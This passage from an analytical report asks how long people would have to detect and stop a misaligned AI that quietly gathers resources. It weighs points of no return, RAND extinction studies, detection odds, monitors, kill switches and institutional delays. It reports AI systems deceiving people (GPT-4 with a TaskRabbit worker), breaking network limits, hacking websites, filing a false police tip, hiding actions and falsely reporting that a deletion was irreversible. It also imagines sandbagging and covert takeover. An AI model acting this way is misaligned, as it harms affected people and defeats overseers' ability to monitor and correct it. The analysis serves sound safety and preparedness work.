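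There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses an attack in which AI agents used a message board to share ways of breaking into computer systems. The foundation has no evidence that any of the agents tried to report or stop the others. Some may have tried without leaving a trace, but the agents who could see the attack from the inside do not seem to have warned anyone.

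## When does the window close?

The 14-month window in the running example assumes that the point of no return comes in month 20. If it came in month 12, the window would last six months, even if the AI bought the same turbines on the same days. When people disagree about how much time humanity would have, they often disagree about which event would make it too late. Some choose the death of the last human being, while others choose the day the developer tries to switch the AI off and fails.

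### If the window closes at extinction

The research organisation RAND used the latest of these events in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025). A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that no one could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that they counted only the death of everyone as extinction. They asked whether an AI could cause it and did not assess whether one would try.

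They examined nuclear war, engineered pathogens and deliberate heating of the climate. They found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction through nuclear war, which would probably leave survivors even if it used every existing warhead. They could not rule out extinction from pathogens, though the AI would also have to reach communities that isolated themselves. Heating the climate could in principle make Earth uninhabitable, but it was unclear what AI would contribute.

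According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the study concluded that an AI would need four things:

- the objective of causing extinction;
- access to key physical systems;
- the ability to persuade or deceive people and avoid detection;
- the ability to keep operating without people to maintain it.

Vermeer's team thought that an AI lacking any of these would fail. They also found that such threats would probably develop slowly enough for people to respond. That is plausible for the pathways they chose. Heating the planet, for instance, would require industrial-scale manufacturing hidden from international monitoring.

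Some of the reassurance comes from the study's choice of extinction as the event. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer estimates that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would have failed by the study's standard, but the survivors might be unable to stop it from doing anything else.

In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (L.A. Times, 2026), Vermeer calls extinction forecasts "prophecies" that depend on untestable assumptions about how events would unfold. That is a fair objection to precise percentages, but a forecast that the threat would develop slowly depends on similar assumptions.

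### Losing control before anyone dies

Critics who work on existential risk replied that the study had measured the wrong event. People who seize power seldom kill everyone they want to rule. They show enough strength to make resistance look pointless, and an AI could do the same, perhaps helped by propaganda and hired workers. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means and at any pace. If the critics are right, the window closes when the AI takes control, so nobody can respond during the years that extinction would take.

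RAND's list of four requirements partly supports this reply. Only one of them, the objective, is specific to extinction. An AI that met the other three would be very hard to stop whatever its objective, so the slow pace of a threat helps people only if they act before the AI meets all three.

In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) treat extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment as separate outcomes that need separate evidence. People could permanently lose influence over the future while remaining alive and even prosperous. In a later RAND paper, *Finding Common Ground in AGI Strategy Debates*, Predd, Baker and colleagues (2026) argue that humanity can realise the benefits of AI only if humans "retain meaningful agency".

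### The Dutch surrender of 1940

The critics' main example is the German bombing of Rotterdam, which by their figures killed 1,150 people, about 0.01% of the country's nine million, and led the country to surrender. If killing so few people can be enough to take control, an AI would need far less than the means to kill everyone.

The figure leaves out the more than 2,000 Dutch soldiers who died fighting the invasion that was already under way. Including them raises the share to nearly 0.04%. This is still tiny, but the bombing worked because the Germans had an army in the country and could credibly threaten to bomb other cities. An AI with no forces would first have to convince people that it could carry out its threats.

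A bigger problem is that the Dutch got their country back. Their government escaped to London and continued the war from there, and Allied armies liberated the Netherlands in 1945. The surrender left the Dutch army unable to respond, but the Allies could still fight. Humanity has no allies elsewhere, unless some AI systems take its side. The example therefore shows that an attacker can take control with few deaths, but not that the loss of control is permanent.

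The German occupation of the Netherlands does support the critics on the order of events. Mass deportations of Jews to the death camps began two years after the surrender, when the Dutch state could no longer protect them. The Germans murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews, more than 100,000 people.

### When people accept the loss

People might gradually hand control to AI, without anyone seizing it, because AI makes them richer, healthier and better informed. David Krueger, who runs a nonprofit working on AI risk, says in the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people are already handing over more and more power as AI automates the economy. In RAND's *Is AI an Existential Risk?* (2024), RAND's Benjamin Boudreaux compares AI to climate change and worries about incremental harms that worsen over time.

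Barnett, in *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, expects misaligned AIs to seek legal rights rather than overthrow governments. If the AIs succeeded, replacing one could violate its rights, so a law that people passed willingly might close off one of their main ways to respond.

In an invented example, people give up 2% of their remaining influence each year in return for 5% more income.

| Years from now | Income compared with today | Influence remaining |
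|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 times | 82% |
| 35 | 5.5 times | 49% |
| 50 | 11 times | 36% |
| 100 | 132 times | 13% |

If people need at least half of their original influence to reverse the arrangement, they can no longer do so from the 35th year. That year would not stand out, because the bargain is the same as in the year before and many people would reasonably think it a good one.

The recognition lag here could be zero, because everyone can see what is happening. The response fails at the decision stage, because people don't have a strong enough reason to stop in any particular year. In an interview with Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud compares this to the English aristocrats, who could see a huge new source of wealth growing up around them but mostly had no part in it and lost their power anyway.

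One objection is that people could train competing AIs that did what they wanted and took no share of power. One answer is that people would probably try this, find that perfect alignment was out of reach, and settle for something good enough.

Even then, the loss might not compound. Suppose people lose 10% of their influence when they adopt imperfect AIs, then use those AIs to make later ones more trustworthy. Their influence could stay at 90% indefinitely, and the window would never close. Governments also might not tolerate powerful systems that their citizens could not control. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone is not permanent disempowerment, because people may keep the right to decide, the option to replace the AI, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The gradual case is therefore most worrying if these safeguards disappear along the way.

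### Does a slow route lead somewhere else?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect a slow transition to end as badly as a fast one. In *What if AI is developed only slowly*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe their predictions as being about "endpoints, not pathways". AI might become truly dangerous in six months, or the field might stall for six years waiting for an insight that takes another six to mature. Either way, they argue, AIs would keep improving, humans could not improve themselves fast enough to keep up, and power would pass to the AIs.

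On one view, the point of no return comes when any collection of AIs *could* take the planet's resources for itself, even if the AIs haven't done anything yet. The collection can include rivals, so competition between AIs wouldn't keep the window open. After that point, the future goes well for people only if some part of the collection deeply cares about them.

A slower route could matter for that last condition. Suppose each year of research has a 5% chance of discovering how to make AIs care about people reliably. Six months of research would have about a 2.5% chance of success, and 12 years about 46%. If the yearly chance is only 0.1%, 12 years gives about 1.2%, so the speed of development hardly matters. Yudkowsky and Soares' conclusion therefore depends heavily on how hard alignment is. A slow route could lead to the same catastrophe, but its slowness is no reason to think it must.

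Soares still considers extinction the most likely outcome, according to Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objects that scientific claims have to be falsifiable. A prediction without a date or a mechanism is hard to test. It is easier to check whether people are losing particular ways of stopping an AI.

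### What would mark the point of no return?

There is no agreed list of such signs. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* found no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control. Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers* describes a taxonomy that separates "deviation" from "bounded" and "strict" loss of control, and warns that society could drift into a "state of vulnerability" to loss of control. Three possible closing points come up repeatedly in these debates.

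| Closing point | What would mark it | What people could still do |
|---|---|---|
| The AI can resist shutdown | The developer tries to delete it, but copies keep running elsewhere | Find the machines, cut off its money and supplies, or build stronger rivals |
| The economy depends on the AI | Authorities know that it is misaligned but leave it on because hospitals, banks or power grids would fail without it | Shut it down and accept the damage |
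| The AI has independent industrial capacity | Its machines run and repair its power plants, data centres and chip factories without human workers | Very little, unless people or rival AIs can defeat it by force |

**Resisting shutdown** is the easiest of these to test, because a developer can attempt a shutdown and see whether it works. If the attempt fails, other people may still be able to act. An escaped copy still needs chips and electricity, which usually have owners who may be able to cut off its access. A government may also be able to reach machines in its own country that a foreign developer can't. The point of no return therefore depends on who is responding and what they can do.

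**Economic dependence** closes the window when people can still switch the AI off but are unwilling to, because doing so would hurt them too much. A hospital could measure its dependence by turning the AI off for a day and checking whether staff could still treat patients. Maintaining a backup system would keep the window open longer, while the fading vigilance that Yampolskiy describes would close it sooner.

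**Independent industrial capacity** would probably come last. According to the RAND study, if a pandemic killed enough people, the infrastructure that AI currently depends on "would almost certainly shut down". An AI that relied on this infrastructure would still need human workers, but it could need them without being under their control. The German occupiers relied on Dutch officials and railway staff for most of the war, and an AI could likewise keep people working through wages, threats or ignorance of whom they were working for. Treating industrial independence as the point of no return may therefore greatly overstate the time available to respond.

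Human decisions can also change when the window closes, as the nuclear pathway shows. RAND's researchers based their conclusion about this pathway partly on today's strict safeguards. CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026) reports their warning that this could change if governments built AI into decisions about nuclear weapons. Doing so would give an AI access that it might otherwise never have obtained.

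### What happens to the 14 months?

In the running example, the first signs appear in month 6 and the response takes 15 months, so it finishes in month 21. Those dates stay the same throughout the table, and only the point of no return changes. The months in the second column are invented.

| Event taken as the point of no return | Month | Response window | Result of the 15-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
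| The AI can resist shutdown | 10 | 4 months | 11 months late |
| The economy depends on the AI | 16 | 10 months | 5 months late |
| Original assumption | 20 | 14 months | 1 month late |
| The AI has independent industrial capacity | 120 | 114 months | 99 months early |

All four rows could describe the same AI, but people have four months to act according to the top row and more than nine years according to the bottom one. The bottom row also doesn't show the harm that acting late could cause. By month 21 the AI can resist an ordinary shutdown and the economy depends on it, so stopping it might take emergency measures as drastic as cutting off electricity that people also need.

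The window can even close before anyone could see the AI accumulating resources. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that is still safely confined, although nobody knows how to align it and other developers are about to build their own. If there is too little time to convince them of the danger, it is already too late. In another of his examples, AI is good at little except persuasion, but it has made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. If either happened before month 6, when accumulation first becomes visible, the point of no return would already have passed and a faster response would not help.

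Uncertainty about when the window closes is a reason to plan for the shorter windows. Suppose the first sign appears in month 6, and the window has a 30% chance of closing in month 10, a 30% chance of closing in month 16 and a 40% chance of closing in month 120. A 15-month response would be in time in only 40% of cases, even though the average window is about 50 months. A response would have to take no more than ten months to be in time in 70% of cases, and no more than four to be in time in all of them.

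## Would people notice in time?

In the running example, the first signs of accumulation appear in month 6 and the point of no return comes in month 20. Agreeing on a response and carrying it out take ten months, so people have until month 10, four months after the first signs, to notice the accumulation and understand what it is.

### What others could see

Anyone who buys turbines, chips and buildings has to deal with many people. The table lists five kinds of sign that an AI is acquiring resources, who would normally see each one first, and how they would probably explain it.

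| Sign | Who sees it first | The usual explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Payments | Banks and payment companies, later tax authorities | A business is paying its suppliers |
| Hardware orders | Makers of chips and turbines, distributors, customs officers | A cloud company is expanding |
| Electricity use | The utility or grid operator | A factory or data centre is opening |
| Construction | Planning officials, contractors, neighbours, anyone with satellite images | An investor expects demand for computing |
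| Hired people | The workers themselves, recruitment websites | A company needs staff |

These signs appear at different times. High electricity use is a late sign, because a site draws little power until its chips are running. The request for a grid connection may come years earlier, so a grid operator could be among the first to learn of a large project.

Larger sites are also easier to notice. Suppose each chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts. A site with 100,000 chips would need 150 megawatts, roughly the average use of 125,000 American homes, and no utility could overlook it. With 1,000 chips, it would need 1.5 megawatts, which is normal for a medium-sized factory.

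Each observer sees only part of the activity. The bank doesn't see the planning application, and the planning officer doesn't know who supplied the chips. Secrecy is also a weak clue, because developers of ordinary data centres often ask local officials to sign confidentiality agreements.

If the AI works through its own developer, whose orders look like ordinary growth, the company's finance staff and engineers are best placed to notice. They can ask who approved an order or what a group of machines is doing.

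### From seeing to recognising

During the Second World War, tens of thousands of people worked at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, where the United States was enriching uranium for an atomic bomb. They could see the enormous plants, but most learned their purpose only after the bombing of Hiroshima. An AI would not have a wartime government's power to keep people quiet, but it might not need that power if its project had an obvious innocent explanation.

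Even a suspicious person can fail to recognise an AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) describes a test by the Alignment Research Center before OpenAI released GPT-4. The model had to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep bots off websites, and it hired a worker through the website TaskRabbit to do it. When the worker asked whether the customer was a robot, GPT-4 made up an excuse.

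A different problem with screening large numbers of companies is that nearly all of them are innocent. Suppose 10,000 companies buy large amounts of computing equipment in a year, and a misaligned AI is behind one of them. A screening test catches that company 95% of the time and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It will flag about 100 innocent companies, so each flagged company has only about a 1% chance of being the right one. If a team of investigators needs two weeks per company, it will take nearly four years to investigate all the flagged companies.

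The odds of identifying the AI's company improve a great deal if two observers share their results. Suppose a bank and a grid operator each run a test with these error rates, and their mistakes are unrelated. Only about one innocent company would fail both tests, while the AI's company would fail both about 90% of the time. A company that failed both would have a 47% chance of being the AI's. Using a single test and cutting its false alarms by 90% would raise the chance to only about 9%.

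In practice, the bank's and the grid operator's mistakes would be related. A start-up that is growing unusually fast may look odd to both for the same innocent reason. The second test would then add less than if their mistakes were independent, though the two observers together would probably still learn more than either could alone.

### Which signs should people look for?

Tkeshelashvili and her co-authors at the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, borrow a method called indications and warning, which US intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to anticipate missile launches and military build-ups. An indicator is a behaviour that would be worrying if it occurred, and an indication is evidence that it has occurred. For example, an AI recruiting people by deceiving them is an indicator, and the record of GPT-4's exchange with the worker is an indication.

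They propose seven indicators of a coming loss of control:

- scheming, or secretly pursuing misaligned goals while appearing aligned;
- manipulation of vulnerable users or of the people operating the AI;
- deception, meaning the systematic creation of false beliefs;
- self-preservation, such as avoiding shutdown or correction;
- unauthorised resource acquisition;
- goal misgeneralisation, in which a system competently pursues the wrong goal once it leaves the conditions of its training;
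- drift, a gradual loss of alignment after deployment.

The fifth is the closest to slowly acquiring resources. It includes gaining access to restricted tools or networks, getting higher permissions, manipulating people into helping, and copying data out to establish a lasting foothold elsewhere. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest looking for abnormal requests to other software, unexpected network connections, unusual requests for permission, and attempts to move data out.

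All these signs occur on computer systems, where the people who run the AI or the network can see them. The signs would not help a bank or a planning office. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether an action is "unauthorised". A developer can check whether its AI had permission to order a turbine, but the turbine maker sees only a customer who has paid. Indicators of physical accumulation would have to cover contracts, connection requests and building work, and somebody would have to collect them in one place.

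The think tank's proposal also includes a scale of warning levels from 0 to 5:

| Level | What people have observed |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation |
| 1 | Worrying behaviour only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings pointing to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use that follow a consistent pattern |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
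| 5 | Controls have failed, corrections don't work and few options for containment remain |

This scale could be slow to respond to a single AI that gathers resources slowly and quietly, because it rises mainly as incidents become more common and more harmful. Such an AI might cause one minor incident and no harm until late in the process, so it could stay at level 2 for most of the 14 months. Level 5 comes close to describing the point of no return, so any useful warning has to come before it.

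Tkeshelashvili and her colleagues also expect deceptive behaviour to go unnoticed for longer in countries with weak institutions or few people able to test AI systems. The response window for the same project could therefore be shorter in those countries.

### What developers can see of their own systems

A developer can read records that no outsider has, including the reasoning that many models write out before they act. It should therefore be able to spot a misaligned AI before any bank or utility could. But it has to find a few bad actions among an enormous number of ordinary ones.

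METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems, examined models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that AI agents inside these companies could plausibly have started small unauthorised operations, but could not have made them very hard to shut down. METR expected such operations to become harder to stop within months, so this conclusion may already be too reassuring. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which covered August to October.

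The first report also documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. In some of them, the agents tried to hide what they had done. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. A shared log would make problems easier to recognize, because people might dismiss an action as a glitch if they only saw it at one company but notice a pattern if they saw it at four.

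What outsiders can learn about these companies still depends on the companies' cooperation. The terms of METR's first exercise allowed any participant to withdraw without the public finding out, as long as it withdrew before approving the release of its information.

Monitors can also miss behaviour that causes no dramatic incident. Suppose a model quietly completes only 40% of its safety research tasks when it could complete 50%. Each failure would look ordinary, and people would notice the difference only if they compared many tasks.

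Purchases leave invoices, so an AI acquiring chips would be easier to catch in that respect than one doing poor work, which may leave no record. But each invoice could look as ordinary as a failed task, so a company might watch a model closely and still miss a pattern in its behaviour.

People cannot reliably depend on a model's own account of its actions. In 2025 an AI coding assistant deleted a company's live database, filled it with more than 4,000 fake user records and wrongly told its operator that the deletion could not be reversed. The operator found out that it could, but the false answer delayed the recovery.

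### Detection and disclosure in 2026

Two incidents from the summer of 2026 give a rough measure of how long people take to notice an AI's actions in the outside world, though neither involved resource acquisition. One AI was looking for a statistic, and the other was doing practice tasks on websites.

The first breach happened on 19 June, Australian time. IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports that OpenAI had asked an internal model to find out how much the government spent per person on skin medicines in communities in Victoria. When the model had trouble finding the figure, it broke into the non-public part of a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI had recorded the breach by 12 August and emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, according to Information Age's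 *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

The second incident happened on 18 July, when Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was generating and performing example tasks on randomly selected webpages. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a form on a Philadelphia police website. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October.

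| | Medicare portal | Police tip |
|---|---|---|
| From the event until the developer detected it | Up to 54 days | 72 days |
| From detection until the developer told those affected | At least 29 days | 9 days |
| Total | 83 days | 81 days |

The totals are almost the same, but disclosure accounts for at least a third of the delay in the Australian case and only a ninth in Philadelphia. Better monitoring would shorten the time to detection (first row) but not the time to disclosure (second row). OpenAI says that its current systems would have detected the Medicare breach and alerted staff for urgent review. Even if they had detected it within a day, the Australian government could still have waited a month to hear about it.

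It can be reasonable to delay publishing details of an incident, because a description of a security flaw may help other attackers before anyone has fixed it. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI has a slower publication track for incidents that affect third parties. (Its count of 84 days mixes American and Australian dates.) The risk of helping other attackers isn't a reason to delay a private warning to the organisation with the flaw.

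Officials didn't recognize the breach as soon as OpenAI emailed them, either. The email went to an inbox for security tips from the public, which attracted hoaxes and which staff checked once a day. They read it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. WVIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) reports that the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September. That was 95 days after the breach.

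*Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the Philadelphia police had the false tip in their records all along, but it was listed as spam and nobody had forwarded it to investigators. Treating it as spam protected the murder investigation, but also meant that nobody asked who or what had written it.

Delays of less than three months are shorter than the four months that the running example leaves for recognition, but they may understate how long recognition would take. Both developers had records of what their models had done, and both eventually chose to tell the people affected. An AI running on machines that its developer doesn't control might leave no such records with anyone willing to search them. The sample is also biased towards short delays, because it can't include incidents that nobody has found.

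OpenAI found the Medicare breach partly by chance, while reviewing earlier activity after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. That more conspicuous incident came to light in July, and without it OpenAI might have found the Medicare breach later or not at all.

### Who is responsible?

Someone who recognises that a project is suspicious still has to work out who is behind it. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called Robot Insurgency. Participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and had to recommend a response to the president.

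They favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they thought the attack came from China, terrorists, a rogue AI or somebody else, so they put great weight on identifying the attacker quickly. Many also thought that if a rogue AI was responsible, it had already spread so widely that an effective response might be nearly impossible.

A half-built data centre with an unknown owner might belong to a foreign government, a fraudster or an AI. A diplomatic protest would have no effect on an AI, and cutting off the power to a foreign government's site could cause an international crisis. Officials who couldn't tell which they were dealing with might reasonably wait for more evidence. Steps that make sense whoever the owner is, such as holding a shipment while someone checks the buyer's identity, would make waiting less risky.

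The exercise began with an attack, so its participants already knew something was wrong. Slow accumulation would give investigators more time than an attack in progress, but less reason to start investigating. Smith and colleagues recorded what participants thought they would need and did not measure how long attribution takes. If attribution took two months in the running example, people would have only two months left to notice the project.

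### Does a longer project mean a better chance of detection?

The case for optimism is that large physical projects are hard to hide and that slow ones stay exposed for longer. If others have the same chance q of detecting a project each month, and the months are independent, then:

chance of detection within n months = 1 − (1 − q)^n

If people have a 5% chance of noticing each month, the chance that they notice within the 14-month window is 1 − 0.95^14, or about 51%.

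But detection in month 19 would be too late for a response that takes ten months. The table compares detection at any time in the window with detection in its first four months. In the last column, friction delays the project by six months while it is visible, which leaves ten months for detection instead of four. This assumes that detection includes understanding what the project is.

| Monthly chance | Detected within 14 months | Detected in time | Detected in time with six months of extra friction |
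|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 25% | 8% | 18% |
| 5% | 51% | 19% | 40% |
| 15% | 90% | 48% | 80% |

If people have a 5% chance of detecting the project each month, they will probably detect it eventually, but there is only a 19% chance that they do so early enough. Six more months of friction would roughly double that chance, even if nobody becomes more vigilant. This is the strongest argument for using friction to help people respond.

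Having more observers helps in a similar way. If five observers each had an independent 5% chance of detecting the project every month, there would be a 64% chance that at least one detected it within four months. But they would have to recognise the project, and a bank, a utility and a planning office could all make the same innocent assumption about it.

The chance of detection probably varies from month to month. A project may consist mostly of paperwork at first and become conspicuous only when building starts. Suppose the chance is 1% in each of the first seven months and 9% in each of the last seven. The chance over all 14 months is about 52%, almost the same as with a constant 5% a month, but the chance of detection in the first four months falls from 19% to 4%.

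The chance that people notice in a given month can also depend on what happened in earlier months. A company that has passed one bank's checks may face fewer questions from the next bank, and people may pay less attention as they get used to large AI projects. The opposite happened after the Hugging Face incident, when one discovery prompted the review that led to others. A failed takeover attempt by another AI could have the same effect on a larger scale.

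The calculation overstates the chance of detection most when existing checks all miss the same projects. If a check misses a project in January because the company's paperwork is in order, it will probably miss it in February too. Suppose that existing checks have a 10% monthly chance of detecting half of all such projects and no chance of detecting the other half. The average chance in the first month is still 5%, but the chance over 14 months is 39%, compared with 51% if every project had a 5% chance each month. More time could never raise it above 50%. A new kind of check that gave the other half the same 10% monthly chance would raise it to 77% within the original 14 months.

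## Can institutions act before the window closes?

In the running example, people who recognise the AI by month 10 still have ten months to stop it. Sceptics argue that institutions would waste those months, because friction gives people more time but doesn't make them better at using it.

### The case that institutions are too slow

An institution can notice a problem and still not act on it in time. According to *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, an OpenAI team saw AI agents communicating through a message board in late May 2026. The team did not interfere, halt the work or tell anyone more senior. OpenAI dealt with the problem only in July, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

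People can be slow to act even when they know something is wrong. On 20 September, an OpenAI model in training got past its network restrictions and put 19 questions to a public chatbot, first asking for the capital of France. Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026) gives the times of these events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 9:50 | The model receives its first reply from outside |
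| 10:02 | The monitoring system raises its highest alert |
| 10:05 | A human reviewer sees the alert |
| 12:34 | Staff stop the run by hand |

A reviewer saw the alert after 15 minutes, but stopping the model took another 149 minutes, so 91% of the delay came after the reviewer knew. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that an automatic stop should have ended the run but failed, which OpenAI said led to "confusion around whether it should have been stopped".

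That was one run at one company, and nobody had a reason to keep it going. A government that wanted to stop a half-built data centre would face owners, lenders and customers with reasons to finish it. It would have to decide which agency was in charge and whether the evidence would satisfy a court. Stopping would cause obvious losses at once, and the benefit would be hard to see because the disaster would never have happened.

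Competition makes it harder for a developer to decide to pause. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. Neither company stopped development altogether, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). If a developer is four months ahead and its rivals keep working, a two-week pause uses up about 12% of its lead, and a six-month pause leaves it two months behind.

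Caution can be expensive even without a pause. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers, an expense that a less careful rival avoids. AiNews reported that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", so one careless company could lower the standard for others.

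Institutions might also wait for visible harm before acting. Suppose no authority will order a halt until the AI has hurt someone, and the AI hurts nobody until two months after the point of no return. Friction that moves the point of no return from month 20 to month 23 also moves the first harm from month 22 to month 25. The authorities would still act too late even if friction added ten years, so extra time has no value if institutions behave this way.

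### What preparedness studies found missing

Three studies help show how ready governments were. The earliest, *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024), examined the US federal government using three imagined emergencies: an AI escapes control while automating AI research, a foreign power steals a powerful model, and a publicly released model helps people make biological weapons. For each, it assessed whether officials would learn of the threat, pass the information to the right people and respond in time.

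Company staff would probably see the first signs of danger, so officials might not learn of them. A presidential order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 had required developers to report the results of certain safety tests, but not dangerous abilities noticed in other ways. In the loss-of-control scenario, some employees are worried enough to warn the government but don't know whom to contact.

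An official who received a warning might not know where to send it, and a senior official might not see why an AI that is good at AI research is a security threat. Wasil and colleagues found little planning for how to respond to such emergencies, and the national report on preparedness did not mention AI as a risk. They proposed that the government halt development, secure the model and assemble experts within 48 hours of detecting the danger, because an effective response might be possible for only days or weeks.

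Those days or weeks come from a scenario in which an AI improves itself very quickly. Institutions would have more time to respond to an AI that slowly accumulates turbines and chips, but the missing phone numbers and plans would delay them in both cases.

A year later, RAND's study of emergency preparedness found similar gaps. Developers had not agreed on how to escalate a warning, and there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response. Detection relied mainly on developers' own testing and monitoring, with little independent checking. RAND also warned that containment might not work if an AI gained significant control over resources before anyone detected the risk. If so, a slow response is also less likely to succeed.

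These two studies identify missing preparations but don't measure how long a response would take. Governments may have filled some of the gaps since, though experts were not optimistic. In early 2025, RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* surveyed 24 US specialists over three rounds about 11 kinds of legal and policy measures. The specialists became more sceptical with each round, and the findings suggested that comprehensive federal action was unlikely in the near term.

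### Measures of last resort

If the early responses fail, governments might consider much more drastic ones. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three that the United States could in theory carry out alone, at short notice and with worldwide reach.

| Measure | Reliability | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions at high altitude, to damage electronics | Highly uncertain | Massive damage to infrastructure people need, and a risk of nuclear retaliation |
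| Shutting down the global internet | Unlikely to work fully, and would hinder the AI without removing it | Severe disruption of essential services |
| Specialised AI tools that compete with the rogue AI or remove it | Speculative, though perhaps the most promising of the three | People might lose control of the tools too |

Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to offer a reliable solution once a rogue AI has spread around the world. This supports the sceptics, but only for that extreme case. The study does not cover local measures, such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Vermeer also predicts that countries that plan together before a crisis will have more options.

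Costly and unreliable measures also take longer to agree on, because leaders need to be surer that the danger is real. In a simple model, acting is worthwhile if

chance that the AI is dangerous × chance that the measure works × harm prevented > cost of the measure

Suppose a dangerous AI would cause 1,000 units of harm. A temporary halt that does one unit of harm and always works is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.1% chance that the AI is dangerous. A drastic measure that does 300 units of harm and works half the time is worthwhile only if that chance is above 60%. Officials could therefore order the halt after the first suspicious invoice, but they might spend months gathering evidence for the drastic measure, and by then the halt may no longer work.

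### When institutions act quickly

Governments and companies took several quick measures in 2026 that took little effort. For example, the US Commerce Department issued an export-control order against Anthropic's two most advanced models on 12 June and lifted it on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The order required no new law or treaty. The surveyed experts had doubted that comprehensive federal action would come soon, and they may still be right, but a government can stop a particular product without a comprehensive policy.

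The order affected models a company was openly selling, so it is weaker evidence about how a government would treat a suspicious project with an unknown owner. Withdrawing a model from customers also doesn't by itself stop the developer from running it.

OpenAI's two pauses are evidence against the claim that competition prevents any company from pausing first. In August the company stopped one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks. After the September incident it paused training of its most capable models, and resumed on 1 October with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The model that had reached the chatbot did not go back into training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company also held back GPT-6.1 Astra when it needed more time to meet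 its safety standards, and acknowledges that its new requirements slow releases.

The company chose these short pauses itself, and much of its other work continued. They show that a leading developer will pause some of its work for a few weeks, but nobody has yet tested whether one would pause for six months while its rivals carried on.

OpenAI has also replaced the automatic stop that failed. Its new system, Control Room, gives every research job an identification number. Before a model produces any output, the software running it must get permission from Control Room, which refuses if somebody has stopped the job. The stop therefore doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. OpenAI's *Control Room* says that output ends within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If Control Room itself breaks down, the models stop too. The Insider reports that this already applied to research on the most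 advanced models and that OpenAI was about to extend it to the rest.

The 35 seconds begin when somebody gives the instruction. In September, most of the 149 minutes might have passed before anyone gave it, so a faster switch alone might have saved little time. Two other changes affect the decision to stop. The monitor, another AI model, can now order a stop without waiting for a person. OpenAI also announced rules in August under which staff must pause a run if they cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). If that rule covered the September run, staff should have stopped it by about 10:32, two hours before they did.

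Under the 30-minute rule, the model stops when people can't agree, rather than running while they argue. A government could similarly suspend a suspicious data centre's grid connection until the owner proved who they were. Such a rule would stop many innocent projects, so it would be acceptable only if the suspension were short and easy to reverse.

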